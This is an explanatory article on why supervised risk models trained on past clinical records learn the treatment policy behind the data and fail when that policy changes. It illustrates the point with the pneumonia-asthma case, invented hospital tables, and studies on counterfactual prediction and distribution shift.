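# How supervised learning depends on past decisions, and what happens when the decisions change

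## What does it mean for a predictor to depend on past decisions?

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to past cases with known outcomes so that the model can predict the outcomes of new cases. In many fields, people made decisions that affected the past outcomes. Doctors treated patients, judges released or jailed defendants, and banks turned some borrowers away. The records show what happened under those decisions, so a model fitted to them predicts what will happen if people keep deciding the same way. But people usually build such a model to help someone decide differently, so the decisions often change.

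The standard example is a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower hospital costs by predicting each pneumonia patient's risk of death, admitting the high-risk patients and treating the low-risk ones at home. One of the models learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The likely explanation is that fewer asthmatic patients died because hospitals took their cases so seriously, often sending them straight to intensive care. A doctor who followed the model would have sent asthmatic patients home, without the hospital care that had probably kept their death rate low.

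### The data, and how the pattern came to light

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 US hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The records included 46 findings for each patient from around the time of admission (age, asthma and other illnesses, blood tests, chest X-ray) and whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The team trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the findings, converted into a probability), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules.

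They scored each model for its intended use by counting the deaths among the patients it rated most likely to survive. Of the roughly 30% of patients rated safest by each model, fewer than 1.5% died. Across the range the team examined, from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

The rule learner also did well. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. One version of the rules met that target while classifying 35% of the test patients as low risk. Of those 1,521 patients, 15 died.

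Neither paper mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from Rich Caruana, one of the project's machine-learning researchers, who published it two decades later with new co-authors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death, and that it stood out because anyone could read it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They said that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, possibly to intensive care.

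People often leave out that "probably" when they retell the story. The doctors were explaining the pattern from experience, and neither of Caruana's accounts includes figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how soon. Some evidence also suggests that treatment was not the only reason the asthmatics did better. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a cohort study of people with severe sepsis, found that those with stable asthma had a 35% lower hazard of death over 28 days than those without asthma, after adjustment for other differences. Those patients were all critically ill, so easier admission to intensive care can hardly explain the gap. Sepsis is a different condition, though, and the asthmatics may still have reached care earlier. The lesson people draw from the pneumonia study requires only that some of the asthmatics' good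 survival came from the way doctors treated them.

The team had considered a clinical trial of the neural network, its most accurate model, but decided against it. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too, and nobody could inspect the network to find out what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are. The team chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

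### Why the test scores gave no warning

Supervised learning relies on the assumption that new cases will come from the same distribution as the cases the model learned from. The same kinds of patient should turn up in about the same proportions, and the same findings should go with the same outcomes. The pneumonia researchers made sure this held in their test by splitting a single set of records at random. The test patients had gone to the same hospitals in the same months as the training patients, and doctors had chosen their treatment in the same way.

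A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the decision maker can see. It can be unwritten. If emergency doctors habitually admit asthmatics at once, that habit is part of their policy. The training policy is the one in force when the data were generated, and the deployment policy is the one in force when people use the model. Testing the model on a random split of old records measures its performance only under the training policy.

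The usual measures of quality have the same limit. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand patients a 10% risk of death, about a hundred of them will die. The other common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On one of the project's two pneumonia data sets, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression.

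Neither measure accounts for what the doctors did. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5 in 100 asthmatics die when hospitals treat them urgently and that 20 in 100 would die at home. A model that gives every asthmatic a 5% risk is then perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. The 20% risk is not in the records, so it cannot affect any score computed from them.

### Two questions that look alike

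A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know what will happen if the patient goes home. The model predicts what usually happens to patients like this one, given what doctors usually do for them. The two are easy to confuse because people ordinarily call both the patient's "risk".

Statisticians use potential outcomes to distinguish what happened from what would have happened under a given action. For each action *a* that someone could take, a case has an outcome *Y*[*a*] that would follow. A pneumonia patient has an outcome *Y*[hospital] and an outcome *Y*[home], and the record can show only one of them. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) writes *Y*[∅] for the outcome if nobody does anything, and argues that a doctor needs this quantity to judge whether a patient requires aggressive treatment. An ordinary supervised model instead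 estimates the distribution of *Y*, the outcome that actually followed, given the patient's features. The distributions of *Y* and *Y*[∅] agree when nobody acted on the cases in the data, or when their actions made no difference to the outcome.

So the asthma rule was a correct answer to the first question. Caruana illustrates this with an insurer that sets prices and reserves, and so needs to predict how many asthmatics will die given the treatment they normally get. For that purpose, a model with the asthma pattern is more accurate than one without it. The same model is dangerous in an emergency room that uses it to decide who gets the treatment.

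The project's researchers knew that they were substituting one question for the other. Their records covered only inpatients, and Ambrosino and colleagues state that any model built from these records had "in reality" learned to predict inpatient mortality. Cooper and colleagues connect the two questions with an explicit assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. One would expect this assumption to fail for asthmatics. Cooper and colleagues add that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

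*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study by several of the same researchers, partly addressed this problem. Its cohort of 2,287 patients from five institutions included people treated at home. It also widened the outcome from death to "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient whom intensive care rescued from respiratory failure therefore no longer counts as a success. But doctors had still chosen who went home, presumably the patients who looked well, so the outpatients' results do not show how the inpatients would have fared at home. Admission to intensive care is also partly a doctor's decision, so the outcome itself depends a little on the policy.

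### Repairing the model or changing the objective

Caruana and colleagues propose using models that people can read and edit to fix this problem. They applied a generalized additive model to the same 14,199 patients. This model computes a risk score as a sum of separate terms, one for each feature and a few for pairs of features. A user can plot each term to see how much it raises or lowers the risk. The version with pairs had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but a user can correct it by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

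The graphs also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect against death, and the authors suspect that this was also because patients with these conditions received earlier and more aggressive care. In slides for a talk in August 2017, Caruana wrote that even with a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, a model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

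Schulam and Saria reply that the asthma rule results from a broader problem with the training objective. They argue that when actions affected the training data, a supervised algorithm will capture relationships created by the policy behind those actions, because it is trained to predict the outcomes that occurred under that policy. Editing the model afterwards addresses only the relationships that somebody has spotted and doesn't change the objective. They propose training models on an objective that targets the potential outcomes *Y*[*a*] directly.

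How much this matters depends on how many such patterns a reader would notice, and readers would probably notice only the ones that look odd. Asthma stood out because its effect had the wrong sign. Suppose that good treatment had halved deaths among cancer patients but left them somewhat above average. The model would still associate cancer with higher risk, as every doctor expects, so nobody would think of repairing the cancer term, although it would badly understate the danger of sending those patients home. The pneumonia model has a possible case in which treatment decisions raised the predicted risk instead. The risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues cannot tell from the graph whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or the jump is an artefact of the model.

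A faulty term is also hard to replace. If the asthma term is set to zero, an asthmatic gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. Raising the term above zero requires a number that the inpatient records do not contain, so an expert has to guess it. Deleting the asthma column before training does not solve the problem either, as Caruana warns. Wheezing and chronic lung disease would still be in the data, and a retrained model could shift part of the pattern onto them.

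Caruana says that "the problem is in the data", and he has a point about the pneumonia study. The researchers' table had no column for what the doctors did after admission and included nobody treated at home, so no choice of objective could have extracted *Y*[home] from it. Schulam and Saria's method requires a record of the actions, and the recorded features must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. They admit that this condition cannot be tested from the data. They describe their approach as complementary to interpretability, which seems right. Their account of the fault is more general, since it explains why the chest-pain pattern was there before anyone had seen it, but a readable model is still one of the few ways to discover that a particular data set has the fault.

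Economists had an earlier version of the argument. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to using relations estimated from past economic data to forecast the effects of a new policy. The standard example is that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. A government that tries to lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher may find that the relation disappears, because firms and workers come to expect the inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. Lucas's argument depends on people changing their behaviour when they see the policy change. In the pneumonia case, the relation between asthma and survival would break down once doctors stopped admitting asthmatic patients, even if the patients behaved exactly as before, because the doctors' response was part of the relation.

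## Why does an accurate predictor absorb the policy behind its data?

The doctors' response gets into a model even when the data have no column for it. Let *x* be what the model sees about a case (age, asthma, blood tests), *a* the action someone took, and *y* the outcome. Let π(*a* | *x*) be the training policy, written as the share of cases with features *x* that received action *a*. The overall frequency of the outcome among these cases is then an average over the actions, in which each action counts as often as the decision makers chose it:

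p(y | x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

The symbol Σₐ means "add up over all the actions". If the only choice is whether to send a patient to intensive care, the sum is the share of patients sent times the death rate among them, plus the share not sent times the death rate among the rest. This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any data set, whatever model you fit to it.

Standard supervised training objectives penalise a model for the gap between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the penalty is smallest when the prediction for each *x* equals p(*y* | *x*), the left-hand side of the equation, which depends on π. Schulam and Saria write that an ordinary model "marginalizes over future actions", meaning that it averages over whatever the decision makers may do next, in the proportions found in the training data. *Boosting the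 interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Yu and colleagues, 2022) likewise observes that hospital risk scores carry hidden assumptions about the treatment a patient will receive.

Now suppose the deployment policy π′ differs from π and nothing else changes. The disease and the treatments work as before, so p(*y* | *x*, *a*) stays the same. But the outcome now occurs with frequency Σₐ π′(*a* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *a*), while the model still predicts the average weighted by π.

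### An invented hospital

The following numbers are invented. A hospital has treated 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of them with asthma, and its doctors send nearly all the asthmatics to intensive care.

| | Sent to intensive care | Not sent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 asthmatics | 950, of whom 76 die (8%) | 50, of whom 15 die (30%) | 91 die (9.1%) |
| 1,000 others | 200, of whom 12 die (6%) | 800, of whom 96 die (12%) | 108 die (10.8%) |

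A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will predict a 9.1% risk of death for asthmatics and 10.8% for everyone else, so asthma looks protective. If we assume for now that, within each row, the patients sent to intensive care were no more or less ill than those not sent, then the risks without intensive care are 30% for asthmatics and 12% for everyone else. Asthmatics are therefore in much more danger without intensive care than other patients are. If the hospital relied on the model's predictions and sent only 200 of the next 1,000 asthmatics to intensive care, 16 of those 200 and 240 of the other 800 would die, for a total of 256 deaths instead of 91.

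Collecting more records would make the estimate more precise but would not move it from 9.1% toward 30%. Going from 1,000 asthmatics to 100,000 would cut the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.09. More detailed inputs have a similar drawback, since doctors also react to details, and a model that has those details can reproduce the doctors' habits more closely.

A test on the hospital's own records would favour the wrong model. The model that absorbed the policy predicts 199 deaths among the 2,000 patients, which is exactly how many occurred. A model that correctly gave each patient's risk without intensive care would predict 420, and an evaluator would probably reject it because that is more than twice the actual number. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) describes how a model built to predict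 untreated risk appears to overestimate risk when researchers test it on people who received an effective treatment.

The two kinds of risk can differ widely in real data too. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) estimated both in *Prediction meets causal inference*, using data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the risk of dying within ten years was about 43% if transplants continued as usual. If nobody received a transplant, it was 59% to 62%, depending on the estimation method. The gap was smaller for a 70-year-old, because older patients receive fewer transplants. The model was a simple illustration, with only age and type of dialysis as predictors, and the no-transplant figures depend on assumptions about how doctors chose the recipients. The paper also cites a review of 16 published models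 of survival on dialysis, five of which were published without an explanation of how transplants were handled.

### Two obvious fixes

If averaging over actions causes the problem, a researcher could try to avoid it. To predict the risk patients would face without intensive care, the researcher could train the model only on patients who did not receive it, or train on all patients with the action as an input and then compute predictions with the action set to "no intensive care". Both methods aim to estimate p(*y* | *x*, *a*), the part of the formula that does not contain π.

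What the doctor needs, though, is the distribution of the potential outcome *Y*[*a*]. Two steps connect them, writing *A* for the action that the patient actually received:

P(Y[a] | x) = P(Y[a] | x, A = a) = P(Y | x, A = a)

The first step requires that, among patients with the same *x*, those who received action *a* had the same prospects as those who did not. It fails if there is an unmeasured confounder, meaning something missing from the data that influenced both the action and the outcome. The second step requires only that the recorded outcome of a patient who received *a* is that patient's *Y*[*a*], which statisticians call consistency. To have patients to learn from on the right-hand side, we also need positivity, which means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each action in the training data.

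In the invented hospital the assumptions hold, so both fixes recover the right answer on average. Of the 50 asthmatics who stayed out of intensive care, 15 died, or 30%. With so few patients, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%, compared with roughly 10% to 14% for the 800 non-asthmatics. The data are thinnest for the patients doctors treat most consistently, who are often the ones a wrong decision would harm most. If the doctors had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, the records would contain nothing about how asthmatics do without it. The same problem can arise over time. Van Geloven and colleagues note in the dialysis paper that if doctors treat all patients of some type within a year, the data hold no information about how such patients would do untreated after that.

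Adding the action as an input lets the model use all 2,000 patients, but the extra patients affect the estimate only through the model's assumptions. A simple logistic regression assumes that intensive care multiplies the odds of death by the same factor for everyone. In the example, intensive care helps asthmatics much more than others, so the regression estimates the risk for an asthmatic outside intensive care at about 23% instead of 30%. A model that allows a separate effect for asthmatics does estimate 30%, but it relies on the same 50 people as before.

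Schulam and Saria reject training only on untreated patients, because selection makes them differ from the patients doctors will use the model on. In the example, asthmatics are half of all patients but only 6% of those outside intensive care. If *x* contains every confounder, a sufficiently flexible model can still be accurate despite this imbalance, given enough data. A model that is too simple will mostly fit the non-asthmatics.

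Groenwold, Moons and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended*, compared the fixes by simulation. They generated data sets of 1,000 people with two risk factors and a treatment that, in most versions, halved the odds of a bad outcome. In half of the scenarios they assigned treatment at random, and in the other half people with higher risk factors received it more often. They then counted how many people would be wrongly treated or wrongly left untreated based on each model's predictions. With random treatment, both fixes led to fewer wrong decisions than ignoring treatment did. With risk-dependent treatment, adding the treatment as an input did best of all the methods tested, and the researchers advise against training on the untreated alone. This is decent support for adding the treatment as an input, although the simulated treatment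 changed everyone's odds by the same factor, as their model assumed.

Neither fix accounts for actions taken after the prediction. QRISK3, a model that British family doctors use to decide whom to offer cholesterol-lowering statins, predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins, but some of the remaining people started during the ten years, which epidemiologists call treatment drop-in. Drop-in makes the predicted risk lower than the risk of someone who never takes statins, and a record of who was on treatment at the start cannot correct for it.

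Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, simulated patients who could start treatment at either of two times, with half of them on treatment at each. They asked how many patients would have a risk above 40% if untreated, as a doctor might when deciding whom to treat. In one version of the simulation, a model that ignored treatment put 2.9% of patients above 40%. A model trained only on patients untreated at the start put 14.9% above it, and a model with the starting treatment as an input put 15.1%. A method that accounts for later treatment gave 29.2%. The two models that considered only starting treatment corrected a good part of the error, but they still missed about half of the patients who needed treatment by this standard.

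### When the doctors see something the records lack

So far, the doctors in the example have had only the information given to the model. Real doctors can also see that a patient is grey and short of breath, and they may act on this without writing it down. In a revised example, half of the 1,000 non-asthmatics are mild cases, of whom 4% would die without intensive care, and half are severe cases, of whom 20% would die without it. The average is still 12%. The doctors can tell the two groups apart and send 40% of the severe cases and none of the mild ones to intensive care, but the records do not show which cases were severe.

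The doctors again send 200 patients to intensive care and leave 800 outside it. Of those 800, 500 are mild cases, of whom 20 die, and 300 are severe cases, of whom 60 die. The records therefore show a 10% death rate without intensive care, but 12% of the whole group would die without it. A model trained only on the 800 predicts 10% for patients left outside intensive care, and so does a model trained on all the patients with the action as an input. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 12%.

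The comparison between actions is also wrong. Suppose intensive care halves the risk of death for severe cases, from 20% to 10%. Then 20 of the 200 patients sent there die, and the recorded death rate is 10% both with and without intensive care. A model with the action as an input would predict the same risk for non-asthmatics with or without intensive care, even though intensive care saved 20 lives.

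The policy has got back in through the part of the formula that seemed free of it. Write *u* for the unrecorded sign. Then

p(y | x, a) = Σᵤ p(u | x, a) · p(y | x, a, u)

and the term p(*u* | *x*, *a*), the mix of mild and severe cases among patients who received a given action, depends on how the doctors sorted them. If the doctors sent 80% of the severe cases to intensive care, the death rate among the remaining patients would fall to 6.7%. If they sent all of them, it would be 4%. The patients' own prospects are the same in each case.

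PREDICT, a heart-disease model from New Zealand, appears to have this problem. It was built on the primary care records of more than 400,000 people and estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, partly from whether a person takes blood-pressure drugs. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs. Her predicted risk was 15%, and it fell to 11% when only the answer about the drugs was changed to "no". This is probably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease and is not included in the model. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that she would be safer without her medication. The paper adds that a model fitted only to people not taking the drugs would also put her risk at around 11%, because it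 would learn from relatively healthy people.

Researchers continue to build such models. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that developed models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should start it. Those models describe patients whom doctors had already judged suitable for ECMO. How well they apply to other patients depends on whether the recorded features capture the reasons for the doctors' choices.

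### Three policies and two models

Since real records show only one of a patient's potential outcomes, Schulam and Saria tested their argument on simulated patients. Each patient spends 24 hours in hospital, where staff measure a "severity marker" at random times. Despite the name, a high value means good health. Patients fall into three equally likely classes, in which the marker declines, declines and then levels off, or stays stable. The records do not show which class a patient is in. A treatment raises the marker by a fixed amount for two hours, and a further dose within that time adds nothing. At hour 12, a doctor wants to know what the marker will be at hour 24 if the patient gets no further treatment.

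The training data came from three treatment policies, called regimes A, B and C. In A and B, the chance of treatment at each measurement depended on the marker's average over the previous two hours. Sicker patients were more likely to be treated under A, with a chance of about 62% when the average was −1 and 38% when it was +1. Under B, healthier patients were more likely to be treated. Both regimes used only recorded measurements, so there was no unmeasured confounder. Regime C started from A's probabilities but multiplied them by 0.2, 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the patient's hidden class. That class also determined how the patient would fare, so C violated the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

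For each regime, Schulam and Saria trained an ordinary model and a counterfactual model. Both were mixtures of three Gaussian processes, which are flexible models for curves over time. The ordinary model learned to predict the marker's future course from the patient's history. The counterfactual model learned to predict its course without further treatment, using an objective that separates the effect of treatments from the rest of the curve. Both models turned the predicted value at hour 24 into a risk score between 0 and 1.

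All six models then scored the same test patients, whom policy A had treated up to hour 12. Because the patients were the same, any disagreement between two versions of a model had to come from the training data. The researchers measured the average change in a patient's score relative to the version trained in A, and the rank correlation with that version (Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank all patients in the same order). They also computed the AUC for identifying patients whose marker would end below zero without treatment.

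| | Ordinary model, A | Ordinary model, B | Ordinary model, C | Counterfactual model, A | Counterfactual model, B | Counterfactual model, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score from A | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| Rank correlation with A | 1 | 0.857 | 0.640 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.562 |
| AUC | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.806 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.829 |

When the training data came from B instead of A, the ordinary model's score for the same patient changed by 0.083 on average, or about eight points out of 100. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.857, which means they ranked a different patient as sicker in roughly 7% of pairs. The counterfactual model's scores barely changed. It also had the higher AUC in regime A, even though the test patients had also been treated under policy A, because the ordinary model was still predicting outcomes with the usual treatment after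 hour 12 when the task was to predict outcomes without it.

In regime C the counterfactual model failed too, and a user could not have detected this from C's data. The model's scores moved by 0.128, and its ranking changed even more than the ordinary model's did. Its AUC of 0.829 was better than the ordinary model's 0.806 there, but slightly worse than the ordinary model's AUC in A or B. So the hidden class lowered the counterfactual model's AUC by more than its objective had raised it.

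The experiment supports the argument about the mechanism well, but it gives little evidence of how much the counterfactual model would help in a hospital. Both models had the same mathematical form as the simulator that produced the data, which would not be the case with real patients. The comparison also tested only predictions of what happens without further treatment. An anonymous reviewer of Schulam and Saria's paper had asked why they did not test predictions under different treatment plans, such as one drug or another at hour 13, but the published simulation does not include such a test.

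### What sets the size of the error

The ordinary model's AUC fell by only 0.021 between regimes A and B, although B reversed the doctors' preferences. The simulation's design probably explains much of why the drop was so small. A treatment wears off after two hours, so only treatments after hour 22 can raise the marker's final value. A stronger action or a larger change of policy can do far more damage.

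For a choice between acting and not acting, subtracting the old average from the new one gives the error directly. Let π(*x*) and π′(*x*) now be the shares of cases with features *x* on which people act under the training and deployment policies. If there are no unmeasured confounders, then

true risk in use − predicted risk = [π(x) − π′(x)] × [risk without the action − risk with it]

The first bracket is the change in policy, and the second is the effect of the action. If either is zero, there is no error. When people stop acting altogether, the change equals the share of cases in which they used to act. In the invented hospital, stopping intensive care makes the first bracket 0.95 for asthmatics. The effect is 30% − 8% = 22 points, so the prediction is 0.95 × 22 = 20.9 points too low. For the other patients, the error is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. The error is much larger for asthmatics partly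 because a larger share of them used to receive intensive care.

A policy that depends strongly on the inputs can reverse the model's ranking of patients by risk. Suppose the hospital had instead sent half of each group to intensive care. The model would have predicted a risk of 19% for asthmatics and 9% for the others. Both numbers understate the risk without intensive care, but they are in the right order, so a doctor could use them to decide correctly who most needs a bed. The order reversed in the original example because doctors treated the higher-risk group so much more often. Pajouheshnia and colleagues likewise expect treatment to affect measured performance more when doctors select high-risk people for it, since this brings the observed risks of high-risk and low-risk people closer together.

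Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, varied the change of treatment policy in a simulated illness. Half of the patients tended to develop a rising temperature and the other half a rising white blood cell count, each on a scale of ten levels. Patients died if they reached level 10, but doctors could treat them at levels 6 to 9, which brought the measurement back to a harmless level. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 patients to predict death and tested it on 1,000 others. The percentages below are the chance of treatment at each time step.

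| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 |
| High temperature, 10% | High temperature, 10% | 0.978 |
| High temperature, 10% | None | 0.963 |
| High temperature, 30% | None | 0.769 |
| High temperature, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.510 |

Treatment did not lower the AUC as long as the policy stayed the same. Withdrawing treatment lowered it only slightly if treatment had been rare, but a lot if it had been common. A patient spends at least four time steps at levels 6 to 9 before dying. With a 10% chance of treatment per step, at most 66% of such patients go untreated through those levels, and with a 30% chance, at most 24% do. When treatment was common, the training data therefore contained few deaths after a high temperature, and the regression assigned high temperatures a fairly low risk. In the last row, the test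 doctors treated the other symptom, so the patients with high temperatures were the ones who died, and the model's predictions were hardly better than chance.

If people instead act more often than before, or start to use a better treatment, the old model overestimates the risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an example from criminal justice, in which a court introduces services that make released defendants less likely to be arrested again. A model fitted to records from before the reform keeps predicting the old, higher risk. The legal scholars Koepke and Robinson call these "zombie predictions".

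A user who knew the old policy, the new policy and the effect of the action could in principle correct each prediction by hand, but the old policy is seldom written down. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) note that "current care" is often so poorly defined that it is hard to say what it would mean for a particular patient, or what would count as treating that patient more aggressively.

The error may be modest when few people are treated and the effect is weak. Sperrin and colleagues also examined the records of 2.97 million patients in England who were not taking statins at the start. Only 5.7% started them within the study's ten-year window, and the estimated effect was small, a reduction of about 10% in the odds of cardiovascular disease. An ordinary model put 22.6% of the patients above a 10% risk, a common threshold for offering statins. The model that accounted for later statin use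 put 26.2% above it, a difference of about 107,000 people. The true difference could be larger, because the method assumes there were no unmeasured confounders. If doctors tended to prescribe statins to people who were in more danger than their records showed, then statins work better than the model estimates, and more people would be above the threshold without them.

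## What kinds of distribution shift follow when the policy changes?

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. A new policy causes one most directly when people act more or less often on the same kinds of cases. But doctors' decisions also affect patients' condition at their next check, which tests appear in the records, and whether anyone records a patient's outcome. A policy change can therefore disrupt a model through several shifts at once, some of which show up in the data much sooner than others.

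### Splitting the data into mechanisms

To keep these effects apart, write the probability of a complete record as a product:

p(x, a, y, r) = p(x) · π(a | x) · p(y | x, a) · p(r | x, a, y)

Here *x* stands for all the features of a case that someone could measure, whether or not anyone did. The new symbol *r* stands for which of those features are recorded and whether the outcome is recorded. So p(*x*) describes the cases that come in, π(*a* | *x*) is the policy, p(*y* | *x*, *a*) describes the results of each action, and p(*r* | *x*, *a*, *y*) describes the record keeping.

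The product holds for any data set, by the chain rule of probability. The useful assumption is that each factor describes a separate causal mechanism, so one can change while the others stay the same.

In the simplest case, a new policy replaces π and changes nothing else. But in practice, doctors act repeatedly, so a patient's current features partly reflect earlier treatment. Ordering a test or following up a patient is also an action, so the policy also affects what gets recorded. And if doctors base their decisions on information outside *x*, p(*y* | *x*, *a*) also depends on how they make those decisions.

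### Concept shift and covariate shift

A concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, p(*y* | *x*). A change in the policy π causes one because p(*y* | *x*) averages over the actions people take. In the invented hospital, the death rate among asthmatics rose from 9.1% to 25.6% when doctors sent only 200 of 1,000 to intensive care. The patients and their findings were the same as before, so nobody could have detected the change from the inputs. It would show only in the outcomes, which can take a decade to observe for a model that predicts heart disease over ten years.

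Calibration fails wherever an effective treatment became more or less common, but the model may still rank patients about as well as before. The model in the example gave non-asthmatics a slightly higher risk than asthmatics, and its AUC was 0.52 under the old policy. Under the new policy, its AUC is 0.38, which is worse than guessing. If the new policy had instead changed everyone's risk in about the same proportion, the patients would have stayed in the same order and the AUC would hardly have changed.

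A covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, with the relation between input and outcome unchanged. Actions taken before the input is measured can cause one. Suppose a second model predicts death from a patient's oxygen level on day two. Of 1,000 patients, 400 have a low level and 20% of them die, while 600 have a normal level and 5% of them die. The hospital then starts treating everyone within an hour of arrival, and only 100 of the next 1,000 patients have a low level on day two. If the death rate at each level stays the same, the model's two predictions remain correct. Its average prediction falls from 11% to 6.5%, and so does the death rate. Its AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.61, because 90% of patients now have the same reading and the model can't rank them against each other.

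This is an instance of a general result proved in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). If a model gives the right probability for every kind of case, it stays calibrated however the mix of cases changes, as long as each kind also occurred in the training data. Its AUC, however, can rise or fall. In diagnosis, the opposite tends to happen, because the disease causes the findings. If a disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms, the AUC stays the same and calibration gets worse.

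To test the theory, van Amsterdam used 1,170 published validations of 342 models for heart disease, comparing each model's AUC in the original study with its AUC on new patients. The relative change varied about eight times as much for models that predict future events as for diagnostic models, as the theory implies. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The data also included no measure of calibration, so they couldn't be used to test the half of the theory that concerns calibration.

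Real models are seldom right for every kind of case. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports that calibration got worse both when groups of patients differed in their recorded features and when they differed in the relation between those features and the outcome. Earlier treatment can also make a model less accurate by changing the relation between a reading and the outcome. In the oxygen example, early treatment moved 300 patients from a low reading to a normal one. If 10% of them die because treatment improved the reading more than the illness, the death rate among patients with normal readings is 6.7% instead of 5%. The hospital would see immediately that low readings had become rare, but it would need outcome data to detect the higher death rate among patients with normal readings.

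### Changes in what people measure and record

Doctors order many tests because they are worried, so the existence of a test result carries information about a patient's risk. Suppose doctors order a blood test for 300 of 1,000 patients, of whom 20% die, and skip it for the other 700, of whom 3% die. A model that sees only whether a patient had the test will predict 20% or 3%, and it will be well calibrated. If the hospital then starts giving everyone the test, the model will predict 200 deaths among the next 1,000 patients when about 81 will occur. It will also give every patient the same score, so it cannot rank them by risk.

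Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, use the term "clinical presence" for the pattern of contacts between patients and staff that determines what gets measured and when. A clinical presence shift is a change in this pattern while the patients and their illnesses stay the same. For the model, this is both a covariate shift and a concept shift, because the recorded inputs change and so does their relationship to the outcome. A hospital can detect the change by counting tests, without waiting for outcomes, but the counts do not show how much less accurate the predictions have become.

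The researchers studied a natural example, the difference between weekdays and weekends. They used the records of 31,692 adults in intensive care at one Boston hospital to predict survival from 21 laboratory tests done in the first 24 hours. Among patients who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on weekday patients and again on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on the same set of weekend patients. They compared the versions by the C-index, which extends the AUC to survival times.

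Switching the training data changed the C-index by 0.011 to 0.020 on average, depending on the kind of model. The change was smallest, at 0.011, for two models that used the timing of tests. One of them also learned to predict when the next test would happen and which tests it would include. For a similar model that ignored timing, the change was 0.016. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that discarding information about test patterns does not make a model more robust. This is plausible, since the results a model receives still depend on which tests somebody ordered. But the standard deviations were around 0.01, so the differences between models could easily be noise. Weekend patients also have worse outcomes than weekday patients, so some of the change may come from differences in the patients rather than the testing.

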